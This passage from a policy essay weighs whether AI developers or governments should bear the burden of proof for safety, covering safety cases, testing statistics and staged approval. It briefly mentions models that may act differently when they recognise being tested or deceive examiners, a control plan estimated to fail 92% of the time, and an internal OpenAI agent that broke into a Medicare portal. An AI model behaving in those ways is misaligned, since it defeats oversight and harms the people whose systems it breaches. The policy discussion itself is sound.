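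His argument is conditional, and Ball could deny that any current model poses a meaningful risk of that kind. But someone has to find out whether one does, so a law would need a simple way to decide which systems require a full safety case. Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates danger, and relying on the developer's own opinion would defeat the purpose. Tegmark would require a demonstration whenever "plausible experts" think a system could cause harm, which seems too broad, since such experts could say that about almost any system.

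Carlsmith's own employer would have to write these safety cases. He is more hopeful about such rules within one country than between countries. If a foreign competitor faces no equivalent requirement, a developer can again argue that a worse rival will build the system anyway. And no international body has the authority over countries that a national regulator has over companies.

### Can anyone prove that a system is safe?

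Ball objected that regulators don't generally ask companies to prove a negative. The aviation authority, for example, doesn't ask for proof that an aircraft won't crash, which nobody could give. It asks for positive statements about parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard. Ball doubted that anyone could make comparable statements about a system that can do almost anything.

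The objection works against a demand for certainty, but supporters of approval needn't demand certainty. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and says that developers of most technologies instead reduce risks to an acceptable level. Tegmark gave the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

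Showing that a risk is that small is much harder than writing the number into a rule. If a system gets through n independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 by testing alone, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For one in a billion, the standard for the worst aircraft failures, it would need about three billion. Aircraft makers avoid this by testing parts and calculating how failures could combine, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates to use in such a calculation. Trials are also informative only if the model behaves the same way outside them, and it might not if it recognises that it is being tested.

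A developer can get around some of this by showing that a model is too weak to do serious damage. This gets harder as models improve, so the burden of proof grows with the danger. Supporters of approval may regard this as an advantage, but they should admit that a standard nobody can currently meet works as a ban. Tegmark said that he and three students had calculated that a popular plan for controlling superintelligence would fail 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. If that is right, no company could make a convincing safety case for superintelligence today, and his approval system would have the same effect as the Statement he helped to publish.

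Ball also objected that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If only an officially approved group could do that, the group would have a monopoly. This objection counts against the bill's rule on possession, and against any ban that leaves no room for research. It counts less against approval in stages. Drug companies test a compound on a few volunteers before giving it to thousands, and an AI laboratory could likewise submit a plan before training, test the system in isolation and then ask permission to use it more widely. The stages have to start early, though. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal system, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered it.

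### Can anyone prove that a system is dangerous?

The opposite default, that a government must demonstrate the danger before it restricts anything, has a similar problem, because the most convincing demonstration of an extinction risk would be extinction. Ball said he hadn't seen persuasive evidence of how AI would cause extinction. Tegmark replied that nobody has seen an extinction yet, because if one had happened, nobody would be left to discuss it.

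This argument also succeeds only against a demand for certainty. People can find evidence of danger before a catastrophe, just as engineers can find cracks in a wing before a crash. Tests can show that a model can plan a cyberattack or deceive its examiners, and smaller incidents can show that its safeguards fail. Such evidence wouldn't prove that a later system will kill everyone, but it could persuade a court or a legislature that the risk was too high, if the legal standard were based on risk. Under a law like Montana's, much would depend on whether judges accepted a forecast as a demonstration.

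Ball himself supported screening DNA orders without waiting for someone to use AI to start a pandemic. He could do so consistently because screening costs little and interferes with few people. A reasonable standard of proof therefore depends on the measure as well as the danger. Requiring a laboratory to report its test results takes less evidence to justify than delaying a release for three months, and a worldwide ban takes far more than either. A single rule requiring strong proof for all restrictions, or for all development, would ignore these differences.

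Carlsmith wants governments to develop the ability to restrain AI if stronger evidence appears, which he calls "building the brakes". He argues that some opponents admit there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, and that in those cases "our plan is to die". That is too harsh on people like Ball, who think the means of restraining AI would themselves be dangerous. But some preparations, such as training inspectors and keeping a register of the largest data centres, don't stop anyone from building anything, and they would take years to put in place if governments started only after the evidence arrived.
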